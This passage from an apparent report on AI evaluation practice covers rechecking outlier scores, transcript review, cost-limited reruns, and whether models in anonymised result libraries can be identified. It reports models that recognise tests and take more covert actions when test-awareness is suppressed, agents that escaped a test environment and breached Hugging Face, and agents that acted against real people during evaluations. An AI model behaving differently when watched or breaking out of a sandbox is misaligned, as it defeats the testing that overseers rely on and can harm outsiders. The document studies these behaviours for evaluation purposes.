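Time limits can also change what a reproducible score means. Terminal-Bench tests agents on complex command-line tasks. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4% with the same scaffold. When the AI research organisation Transluce reran the test, it found a larger gap of 11.4 points (*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent*, 2026).

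GPT-5.1 Codex again did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex in the rerun but, judging by the transcripts, timeouts may be the reason. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%, and the instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer model was 7 points ahead. Those tasks are probably the quicker ones, so its lead might not hold on the whole test with more time. A rerun with a longer limit would test the explanation directly.

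### When a model recognises the test

To find out how often models recognise tests, Anthropic researchers looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of the company's models. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the researchers found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

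Models can suspect that they are being tested without this appearing in their transcripts. In one alignment evaluation, roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a remark that it might be in a test. Evaluators who rely on such remarks will probably miss many cases.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

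An overall average can't show whether a model behaves differently when a test looks artificial, however many times the test is run. Suppose half of a test's settings look artificial and half look like ordinary use. Model A behaves safely in every artificial setting and in no realistic one, while Model B behaves safely half the time in both. Both models average 50%. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this limitation with an example of this kind. To detect the difference, evaluators have to compare artificial and realistic versions of the same task, although some tests, such as competitive benchmarks, have no realistic version.

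Comparing a model with a precedent library could easily fail to reveal that it behaves better when it recognises the test. If most earlier models did the same, the whole reference group would look safer than it was, and the new model would look normal.

### A real jump in capability

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

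Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found in the public evidence a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear, because spending on the search had risen sharply along with the number of flaws reported.

UK AISI also ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on exercises where an agent hunts for hidden text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results make an error in Anthropic's own testing a much less likely explanation for the jump.

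Suppose scores on a hacking test usually rise by two points a month and vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model seven months ahead would score 14 points above the trend, or 2.8 standard deviations. That would look suspicious but fall just below a cutoff of 3. If the custodian flagged it, an evaluator would be wrong to reject the result just because the model had not improved equally on every other cybersecurity test. Mythos Preview, for example, was far ahead at some tasks and about level with a competitor on others.

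### Checks in order of cost

An evaluator can stop as soon as a check explains the result. The order of checks in the table is typical for agent evaluations, but for a short multiple-choice test, running the model again may cost less than paying an expert to read the answers.

| Step | What it can rule out | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the record | Known differences in questions, model version, settings or limits | Details that nobody recorded |
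| 2. Rescore stored answers | Errors in how software or graders judged the answers | Faults that occurred before the software saved the answers |
| 3. Read transcripts | Obvious cheating, broken tools and timeouts | Contamination, and recognition that the model doesn't mention |
| 4. Repeat with the same set-up | Chance and one-off failures | Anything built into the set-up |
| 5. Repeat independently | Faults specific to the first evaluator | Contamination, and errors that both evaluators share |
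| 6. Vary elicitation | Prompts, budgets or time limits as the main cause | Effects of conditions that stayed the same |

In the six-evaluator example, the sixth evaluator's score of 74% means 296 correct answers out of 400. The other five averaged 62%, or 248 correct answers, so re-validation has to explain a difference of about 48 answers. The record might show that the sixth evaluator used an easier version of the test. If it doesn't, one of the other evaluators could rescore the 400 stored answers with its own software. If the score dropped to about 62%, the sixth evaluator's scoring would be the cause, and nobody would need to run the model again.

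Rescoring works only if the evaluator saved enough of the model's output. In the Pythia case, any scoring software would have scored the empty answers zero again. A library should therefore ask evaluators to keep the raw, untrimmed output.

If rescoring changes nothing, the evaluator can read a sample of transcripts. Suppose the model had web access and got the extra 48 answers by finding the answer key. These would make up 16% of its correct answers, so a random sample of 20 correct answers would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. The evaluator would also need to read some wrong answers to find broken tools and timeouts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts at UK AISI, which found refusals, tool faults and software bugs that can distort pass rates.

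The last three steps require new runs, whose cost varies widely. Narayanan's project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. But *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one pass through the GAIA benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829 before savings from reusing stored text. It also reports a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

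### Reading long transcripts with Transect

Transcripts of agent tests can be hundreds of pages long. In October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, open-source software that turns a transcript into an interactive report. According to *Transect* (UK AISI, 2026), reviewers can use the software to follow a run, find behaviour worth investigating and check their interpretation against the original text.

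Transect divides a run into turns, one for each output from the agent. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as messages from a human operator or the number of tokens used. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories defined by the evaluator. The report shows all of this on one timeline, with links to the relevant passages.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. The analysis showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to form hypotheses, which a reader of the final paper could easily have missed.

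Transect can show reviewers where to look when they re-validate a result. They could check, for example, whether an agent began to fail after the software had shortened its record of earlier work. But the labels can be wrong, and several AI judges may agree on the same mistake. Labels for sub-agents are also based on their instructions, not their actions. If a sub-agent was told to review the literature but downloaded an answer key instead, it would still have a label like "literature review".

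Pilditch and colleagues also acknowledge that Transect can't make up for too few runs or separate the effects of the model from those of the set-up without further evidence. Transect reads logs from Inspect AI and OpenClaw, an agent framework, so a library would have to convert logs from other harnesses before using it.

### Using optstop to limit the cost of repeats

Another UK AISI tool, optstop, helps evaluators decide when they have enough data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it repeatedly calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. The tool stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, when the interval is narrower than a target set in advance or has almost stopped shrinking.

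The target is based on the width of the interval, not on whether the new score agrees with the old one. This matters in re-validation because an evaluator free to stop at any time might stop when the rerun gave the expected answer.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Each had about 200 items and ten attempts per item, or roughly 2,000 trials. The software would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

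These savings depend on the test's design. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that a test with fewer planned trials may save less. In the six-evaluator example, the model answers each of 400 questions once. Pilditch's experiments used a target interval 5 points wide, which a rough calculation suggests would require almost 1,800 independent answers for a score near 62%. The rerun would therefore probably use all 400 questions unless the interval stopped shrinking first. With a target of 12 points, it could stop after about 310 questions and still distinguish a score of 62% from 74%.

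Evaluators must present the items in random order, since an early run of easy questions would bias the result. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop is more conservative by default, because a single success at a dangerous task could be important. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch validated this safeguard separately.

A run with optstop, like any repeat with the same set-up, can be precise and still wrong. In Pythia's case, it would have efficiently reproduced the incorrect score of zero.

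### What a second score of 63% settles

Suppose none of the cheaper checks explains the score of 74%, and another institute runs the model on 400 questions of its own. It gets 63%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 400 + 0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 400) = 3.3 percentage points

The 11-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors. If both runs had the same underlying score, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

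That slightly overstates the evidence, since the institute rechecked the 74% because it was high. The highest of six ordinary results is on average about 1.27 standard errors above the true value, or 3 points here. A rerun would typically score about 3 points lower even if nothing were wrong, which leaves about 8 points to explain.

The evidence would be stronger if both runs had used the same 400 questions. Suppose the model answered 60 questions correctly only in the first run and 16 only in the second. The gap would still be 11 points, but it would equal 5.2 standard errors, because differences in difficulty between two question sets could no longer contribute to the gap.

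The rerun's result matches those of the first five evaluators and makes chance an unlikely explanation for the sixth evaluator's 74%, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. The sixth evaluator may have made a mistake, used easier questions or found a better prompt, or the provider may have changed the model between the two runs. If the prompt was better, 74% could be the more accurate measure of what the model can do.

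The two institutes could look for the cause of the difference by swapping prompts and settings. If the second institute also gets 74% with the first one's prompts and settings, these are probably the cause. If it still gets 63%, the cause is more likely to be the first institute's equipment or the service through which it reached the model. Until they know, the library should keep both scores, because their average, 68.5%, might not describe the model under either set of conditions.

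### The bias from rechecking only high scores

Evaluators who recheck only surprisingly high scores will make the library's average too low, even if every recheck is accurate. Suppose the original scores are sound and vary only by chance, following a normal distribution. If the custodian replaces every score more than one standard error above the true value with a new one, the average will tend to fall below the true value.

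About 16% of scores are that high, and on average they are 1.53 standard errors above the true value. Their replacements will on average equal the true value. The library's overall average therefore falls by:

0.159 × 1.525 = 0.24 standard errors

The shift in the average score is only about 0.6 percentage points for a test with 400 questions and a score near 62%, and 2.4 points for an agent test with 26 tasks and a 50% success rate. If developers got their own low scores rechecked in the same way, their averages would rise by the same amount. The difference between developers' results and outside evaluators' results would then partly reflect who had asked for rechecks.

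Rechecking unusually low scores as well would remove this bias but understate the spread of scores. If the custodian replaced every score more than one standard error from the true value in either direction, the average would be right, but the standard deviation would shrink by 28%. The smaller standard deviation would cause more false alarms later, just as deleting outliers would.

It is safer to keep the original score beside the new one and correct a record only when someone finds a fault. Evaluators also have to look for faults in both high and low scores. If they check only high scores, bugs that make models look weak or harmless will stay in the library.

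### Repeating a sample of results

Raza and colleagues propose checking results that nobody has flagged. In their framework, an independent evaluator repeats 2% of submissions using the original test materials and settings. The sample covers each contributing organisation at least once per cycle. The remaining checks focus on scores near the framework's safety overrides, such as the 80% threshold for Oversight, where a small error can move a system by several bands.

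If a new profile falls outside the confidence interval of the original, the evaluator flags it. A governance body uses the recorded evidence to settle any dispute and logs the outcome.

A 2% sample can't find most errors. It would include 20 of 1,000 submissions, and if 20 of the 1,000 were wrong, a purely random sample would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. The sample's main value is that every contributor knows a check is possible. The custodian could also use it to estimate how common errors are, but only after correcting for the extra checks near the overrides. If more than 20 organisations contributed, checking at least one submission from each would require more than 2% of the 1,000.

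The rule for flagging differences also needs care, because it ignores the uncertainty in the new score. If the second evaluator used a fresh set of questions of the same size, about 17% of sound scores would fall outside the original 95% interval. With eight independent scores in a profile, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 77%. Raza and colleagues avoid many of these false flags by fixing the questions and the random seed. But a repeat with the same materials will also reproduce any errors in them, such as a wrong answer key. Raza and colleagues haven't yet published results from using these rules.

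### When nobody can repeat the test

Sometimes the model is no longer available, or the test conditions have changed. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken action against real people during an evaluation. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs these tests. If a model scores lower after these changes, its old score wasn't necessarily wrong.

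Old software is often easier to restore than an old model. Batzner and colleagues recreated the software environment that HELM had used, including the older version of pandas, and reproduced HELM's original product pairs. For open models, evaluators can also keep a copy of the model. For a closed model that its developer has retired, they can only check the record, rescore stored answers and read transcripts. They can't substitute a newer model from the same developer, because a different score might reflect differences between the models.

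The custodian could label such a result "unusual, could not be repeated" and let users calculate the normal range with and without it. Every Eval Ever's maintainers mark disputed results in a similar way. Where possible, though, the custodian should send flags within weeks of a test, while the evaluator still has the logs and access to the model.

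## Can evaluation profiles be anonymised and still be useful?

A custodian can remove the names from a profile, but exact scores, dates and settings will often identify a well-known system anyway, and fair comparisons need those details. The most promising compromise is for the custodian to keep the full profiles and the identities private and show other people less detail. That preserves most of the library's uses, but everyone else then has to trust the custodian.

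### Who would benefit from anonymity

Developers have the most to lose from a named result. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that AI companies resist giving auditors access to their models because they worry about trade secrets and privacy. It describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A company that wants such terms probably won't send unflattering results to a shared library under its own name.

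Evaluators might want anonymity too. An institute may hesitate to submit a result that could turn out to be wrong, or one that would annoy a developer whose models it hopes to test again.

Removing names does not protect secret test content. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* omits model names and also withholds details of its high-risk tests. A library would have to withhold such details too, whether or not it named the systems.

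Anonymity might lead evaluators to share results they now withhold. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of the report, but had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies. It then published combined results without labelling models or companies. This suggests that anonymity can make publication easier, but the institute doesn't say it would otherwise have published nothing. It has also published named results, such as those for Claude Mythos Preview.

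UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, called the five models tested Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that other readers couldn't tell which models the institute had tested, or whether it had access to the latest versions.

### The case for names

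Every Eval Ever names the models in its records, so anyone can repeat a test or notice that two records concern the same model. The conflict between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores was visible only because both records included the model's name. Batzner and colleagues also handle errors through open corrections and retractions, which outsiders can check more easily if they know which model a record describes.

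Names matter to customers as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested four leading models to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably, and ranked them in a public table. A customer can use the ranking to choose a safer model, and the developer of a weak one has a reason to improve it, but only because the models are named.

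MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, has published both anonymous and named results. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed systems, 35 of which got a lower grade when attacked than in ordinary safety tests. That is useful evidence that jailbreaks work, but it can't help anyone choose between the systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the scores for a similar draft test in Chinese are anonymous because the test is still under development. For its more established English and French tests, MLCommons publishes results for all the systems.

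A library could similarly name systems whose results are already public and reserve anonymity for results it wouldn't otherwise receive. But the named records would help readers identify the anonymous ones.

### How a reader could work out the name

Suppose a reader wants to identify the office agent behind an anonymous profile in the library. They could start by listing the agents available on the test date. The profile's settings might rule out models that can't read images or handle long documents. If the profile gives both the cost of the test and the number of tokens, the reader can calculate a price per token and compare it with published price lists. They can then look for a remaining candidate with similar published scores, and compare any answers in the profile with how that model is known to answer.

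A few technical details can quickly narrow the search for an anonymous model's identity. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Its provider chose to remain anonymous, and about 300 attempts to make the model reveal its identity failed. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, compared its technical description with the platform's catalogue of 422 models. Only six had the same input and output limits. Of those, only one accepted the same types of input, although Xi treated this last match as supporting evidence because such descriptions can be out of date.

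Xi then sent the same prompts to Ox Alpha and the candidates and compared the token counts. Ox Alpha used exactly 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whatever the length of the prompt. A constant difference suggests that two models split text in the same way and that one adds a fixed hidden instruction. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference on short prompts, but not on long ones. On 26 August, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had correctly identified the family and version, but not the "Flash" variant.

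This approach doesn't always work. Another model in Xi's study has stayed anonymous for more than eight months. Xi could also send prompts to Ox Alpha, whereas a library user might have only the stored profile. But a profile that included input limits, output limits and token counts would give that user much of the same evidence.

Whether a profile is anonymous also depends on who reads it. A developer would probably recognise its own system, and an evaluator that had tested it privately might too. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026, the same information may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. The guidelines concern personal data, so they generally wouldn't apply to AI systems' test scores, but the principle is just as relevant. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk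 of identification can also grow over time, as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.

### How much information identifies a system

We can measure identifying information in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. When the Network's institutes named two models but didn't reveal which was Model A, they left readers one bit short of the answer. Singling out one of *N* equally likely systems takes:

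bits needed = log₂(*N*)

Singling out one of the 22,235 models in Every Eval Ever takes about 14.4 bits of information. But evaluators concentrate on a few leading systems, and singling out one of the 24 most often evaluated takes only 4.6 bits. Identifying the developer takes even less, because five companies made 23 of those 24 systems, and choosing one of five takes at most 2.3 bits.

Even a short profile can carry more information than that.

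| Detail in the profile | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Release month, within the past two years | 4.6 bits |
| Five scores, each in one of five bands | 11.6 bits |
| Five scores, each with ten distinguishable levels | 16.6 bits |
| Eight scores, each in one of five bands | 18.6 bits |

The last row describes a profile with one band for each of the eight dimensions that Raza and colleagues use. Their bands are coarse, but they allow 390,625 combinations, far more than there are models in Every Eval Ever.

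These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every level is equally likely and that the scores are independent. But a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Suppose a reader who knows the first of five scores can narrow each of the other four to three plausible levels. There are then 10 × 3⁴ = 810 likely combinations, or 9.7 bits. If the 22,235 models were spread evenly among them, about 27 would share each combination, so the scores alone wouldn't identify a model. But if the candidates were 24 leading systems spread at random, each would have a 97% chance of being the only one with its combination.

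Leading systems often have similar scores, which makes them somewhat harder to identify. Suppose all 24 systems score within the same two levels on every test, leaving 32 possible combinations. If the scores varied independently, a given system would still have a unique profile about 48% of the time.

The calculations also assume that the reader has comparable scores for all the candidates. Those scores may not exist for a private test or an unreleased model, so anonymity works best in those cases. It may weaken when the developer releases the model and publishes its own scores. Differences between evaluators can also lead the reader to identify the wrong system, and a developer could then get the blame for another company's result.

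### Recognising a model from its answers

Individual answers can identify a model much more easily than average scores can. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models tend to give the same few answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. One might say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most say "lavender".

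Parikh counted how often each model gave each answer, and then looked for the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. The score for each candidate is:

score = sum of log((*n* + 0.1) ÷ (*N* + 0.1*V*))

For each question, *n* is the number of times the candidate gave that answer before, *N* is the total number of earlier answers it gave, and *V* is the number of different answers from all models plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a candidate. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in five of six earlier answers, another said it in none of six, and *V* is 20. The fractions are 5.1 ÷ 8 and 0.1 ÷ 8, so a new "petrichor" is 51 times as likely from the first model as from the second, which is about 5.7 bits of evidence for the first model.

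| Questions, with one answer each | Correct model | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

A random guess would name the correct model 1.1% of the time. With all 96 questions, every remaining mistake named another model from the right family, so the answers would still have identified the developer in most cases. When Parikh gave 14 models an extra instruction, such as a made-up name and personality, accuracy fell by 6 to 16 points.

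Single-token answers can also help identify a model's family if there are enough of them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected many such answers from each of 165 models and assigned 59.5% of the models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance. Formatting can also help identify a model. In earlier research summarised by *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), a classifier identified which of five chat systems had written a text 97.1% of the time, and 73.1% of the time from formatting marks alone.

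Some models answer when asked who they are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put this question to private models under codenames on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. It traced 64 models to ten providers and could not identify another 14.

A custodian could rewrite the answers before sharing them, but that wouldn't remove all the clues to the model's identity. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that paraphrasing weakened identification but left a substantial signal. Rewriting would also make the answers useless for rescoring, since the new text might be right where the original was wrong. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that small alterations to images also make identification harder, but reduce the images' fidelity and usability.

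A model's answers can also give clues about who evaluated it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the hardware and software used to run a model leave detectable traces in the text it produces. If only one institute used a particular combination, its logs might reveal where the test took place. An attacker could also use the logs to learn which software to search for weaknesses.

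Most of these studies identified models from text or images, so they are weak evidence of how often average scores alone would identify a model. The risk is therefore clearest for item-level results. Even without the text, 400 right-or-wrong marks can carry up to 400 bits of information, and a reader could match them to a public log of the same test. A library that shares such results for rescoring can't promise that the models will stay anonymous to everyone who receives them.

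### Ways to hide an identity, and what they cost

The methods in the table can be combined, but each makes at least some comparisons harder.

| Method | How it works | Cost to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | A code such as "System 17" replaces the name | Separate codes for each test hide which results concern the same system |
| Coarse bands | A range replaces the exact score | Large differences within a band disappear |
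| *k*-anonymity | At least *k* systems share every combination of identifying details | Unlike systems end up in the same reference group |
| Delayed release | The custodian holds profiles back for a fixed time | Recent systems are missing |
| Tiered access | Approved users see more than the public does | Other users can't check the comparison |
| Secure computation | Software compares hidden scores and releases only the result | Users can't inspect the records for mistakes |

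If the custodian uses the same pseudonym for all of a system's results, evaluators can recognise duplicates and follow changes, but readers can combine every clue about the system. If each result has a different pseudonym, the clues are harder to combine, but ten tests of one model might look like tests of ten models.

Reporting figures in bands can hide errors the library is meant to reveal. The office agent's incorrect rule-breaking rate of 1% would fall in the same band as an unremarkable 4.9%, so the custodian would need the exact figures to notice the problem.

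To achieve *k*-anonymity with *k* = 5, the custodian makes details such as dates and sizes less precise until each profile shares its release period, type and size with at least four others. That might require replacing release months with years. If scores rise by two points a month, systems in the same group could then differ by 22 points just because one came out in January and another in December. If all five systems in a group come from the same company, a reader who can't identify the system still learns its developer. Exact scores can also identify a system unless the custodian treats them as identifying details and makes them less precise.

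Delaying release protects a developer's plans more than its identity. By the time the custodian releases a year-old profile, the model is probably public and readers have more scores to match it against. If scores rise two points a month, the newest available profile would also be about 24 points behind current systems.

Tiered access avoids some of these losses. Brännvall and colleagues describe a secure environment in which approved people work with the data but can't take it away. The operator logs what they do, stops them from importing outside data without permission, and reviews every result before it leaves. In such a library, an evaluator could compare a new score with the exact earlier scores and take away only the conclusion, such as "2.9 standard deviations below the reference group".

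The review has to consider several results together. If the average of 30 scores is 62.0 and the average without one system is 61.5, anyone can calculate the missing score:

30 × 62.0 − 29 × 61.5 = 76.5

Secure computation would hide the scores even from the people running the comparison. In multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers both far too slow for running large language models, but suggests that they could be practical for smaller tasks such as combining scores. A library mostly needs averages and measures of spread, which are much easier to calculate. However, encrypting the scores also makes errors in them harder to notice.

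### Testing whether the profiles are anonymous

The custodian could try to re-identify profiles before sharing them. *VCBench* (2025) did this with profiles of company founders. The researchers asked AI models to identify 300 successful founders, who were probably the easiest to recognise, and removed or blurred details that revealed who people were, such as institution names and exact dates. A custodian could run a similar test on the best-known AI systems, giving the attacking model web access and all the public scores.

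A failed attack would be weak evidence of safety. Brännvall and colleagues stress that the data may be well protected or the test may be too weak, so testers should first try their method on cases where they know the answer. Even if the attacker identified none of only 30 profiles, the true success rate could be almost 10%. An average success rate could also hide that one famous system was easy to recognise.

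### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result, even if they have other information. The custodian adds random noise so that changing one record has only a small effect on the probability of any result. For two sets of data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, the rule is:

P(result from *D*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(same result from *D*′)

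The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At *ε* = 1, changing one record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

Suppose a custodian wants to publish the average of 30 scores, each between 0 and 100, and the number of scores is public. Changing one score from 0 to 100 would move the average by 100 ÷ 30 = 3.33 points. A standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is the largest possible change divided by *ε*, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale:

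√2 × 3.33 ÷ 1 = 4.7 points

The published average would be within 10 points of the true one about 95% of the time. That may be acceptable for describing a broad trend, but it is a serious problem for an outlier check. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a check that flags results three standard deviations from the average would normally have a threshold of about 15 points. Allowing for the noise raises the threshold to about 21 points. The check could then miss a score that was 18 points too low because of a bug.

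The noise depends on how many scores there are and on what the custodian wants to protect.

| What the custodian publishes, with *ε* = 1 in total | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| One average of 300 scores | 0.5 points |
| One average of 30 scores | 4.7 points |
| One average of 30 scores, hiding all six scores from one developer | 28 points |
| Eight averages of 30 profiles, one for each dimension | 38 points for each average |

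The last figure is so high because the eight averages have to share one privacy budget. If each used *ε* = 1 instead, the noise in each would stay at 4.7 points, but the overall guarantee would weaken from a factor of 2.72 to almost 3,000. The custodian could also halve the noise by treating all scores below 40 as 40 and all scores above 90 as 90, but this would distort the extreme scores.

Differential privacy therefore works better for publishing statistics from a large library than for checking one result against thirty others. For that kind of check, an approved evaluator would need access to the real scores in a controlled environment.

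### Repeating a result when the identity is sealed

Anonymity conflicts most directly with re-validation, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing which system to test. Raza and colleagues require the agent's configuration, among other details, for an independent rerun, and that configuration has to specify the model. An outsider could still rescore anonymous answers, but those answers might reveal the model.

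Sealed identities offer a way round this. The custodian keeps the private key that links profiles to systems, and opens a record only when someone has a good reason to question it. Suppose a foreign institute doubts the office agent's 1% rule-breaking rate. The custodian looks up the agent, asks the original evaluator for its logs and, if necessary, pays a second evaluator to repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. The foreign institute learns that the corrected rate is 9% and that the logs had missed some actions, but not the agent's name.

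UK AISI's 2024 results are a partial example of this arrangement, since the institute knew the models' identities and each developer could examine its own findings. Having a second evaluator repeat tests for outsiders would go beyond this. That evaluator would have to know the model's identity or be able to work it out, so confidentiality would depend on a contract as well as a codename.

The foreign institute would also have to trust that the custodian had tested the right system. A cryptographic hash could help. This is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When a profile enters the library, the custodian could publish the hash of a file containing the system's name, its version and a long random number. If someone later opened the seal, an auditor could confirm that the custodian hadn't substituted another name. The random number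 prevents readers from identifying the system by hashing all known model names and looking for a match. Xi recommends a similar commitment for people who want to prove they identified a model before its developer revealed it.

A hash can't show that the original name was correct. Parikh checked 96 services that offered 13 openly available models through OpenRouter, and four didn't match the model they claimed to provide. One was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Another was probably running the right model with its reasoning turned off, and the other two mismatches remained unexplained. An evaluator that used the mislabelled Gemma service would have hashed the wrong name without knowing it.

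The evaluator could reduce this risk by asking the model some identifying questions during the test and sealing the answers with the model's name. This should be inexpensive, since Parikh's whole check cost $7.20. Bicakci describes stronger evidence for systems that run on protected hardware. The hardware can produce a signed record of the exact model, instructions and input that led to a result, without exposing the model. Bicakci designed this for AI systems that help assess grant applications, building on an earlier proposal for AI safety tests. The signature shows that the approved software ran and that nobody altered the result, but not that the test was any good. Using this method on a closed model would also require the developer's cooperation.

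The key would be an attractive target, because one theft could reveal every system in the library. The custodian could split it among five institutions so that any three could open a record together, but fewer than three could not learn anything from their shares. This would make theft harder and re-validation slower. A contact code in each record would at least let the custodian alert the original evaluator at once, without opening the seal.

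## How have shared comparison systems worked in other fields?

Measurement laboratories, banks and airlines have used shared records for decades to find errors that a single organisation would miss. The banking system is most like a precedent library, because supervisors know which bank submitted each result while the public sees mostly summaries.

| System | What participants submit | Who sees the names | What follows an unusual entry |
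|---|---|---|---|
| Key comparisons between measurement laboratories | Measurements of a shared object or quantity | Everyone | The laboratory rechecks its work |
| Benchmarking of European banks | Results from their risk models | Supervisors | The supervisor asks for an explanation |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Accounts of unsafe events | A few NASA staff, for a short time | An analyst may phone the reporter and send out a warning |

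### Measurement laboratories

A kilogram has to be the same in Canada and Germany. National laboratories check this through key comparisons. These support the 1999 Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), under which laboratories recognise one another's measurement certificates.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, keeps the results in a public database. According to BIPM, at the end of 2025 the agreement covered 258 institutes, and the database held 2,010 comparisons and 26,157 claims about what individual institutes can measure and how precisely. Other institutes review each claim before publication, mainly against comparison results, according to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). But in chemistry and biology, some regional chairs approved claims before the assigned reviewers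 had finished, though BIPM reports that the chairs handled this better in the latest cycle.

Expert committees choose the comparisons, and a pilot institute runs each one. The record names the participants and gives their individual results and uncertainties. According to BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the protocol fixes how participants handle the shared object and report results, but not necessarily how they measure, because the purpose is to compare what each institute can do.

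Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, and a well-equipped laboratory can measure mass directly from it. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) describes the latest comparison, in which ten institutes did this. Seven used balances that compare weight with an electromagnetic force, and three used silicon spheres, whose mass can be calculated from the atoms they contain. Each institute measured one or two weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared all 18 with its own standards.

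### Degrees of equivalence and the normalised error

The pilot institute then calculates a reference value. For the kilogram, this was an average weighted towards institutes with smaller uncertainties. An institute's degree of equivalence is the difference between its result and the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that difference. Expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives about 95% coverage.

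Dividing the difference by its expanded uncertainty gives the normalised error:

*E*ₙ = (*x* − *x*ᵣ) ÷ √(*U*² + *U*ᵣ²)

Here *x* is the institute's result, *x*ᵣ is the reference value, and *U* and *U*ᵣ are their expanded uncertainties. Suppose an institute's result is 30 micrograms (µg) above the reference value, its uncertainty is 40 µg and the reference value's is 30 µg. The normalised error is 30 ÷ √(40² + 30²) = 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, which counts as agreement because it is between −1 and 1.

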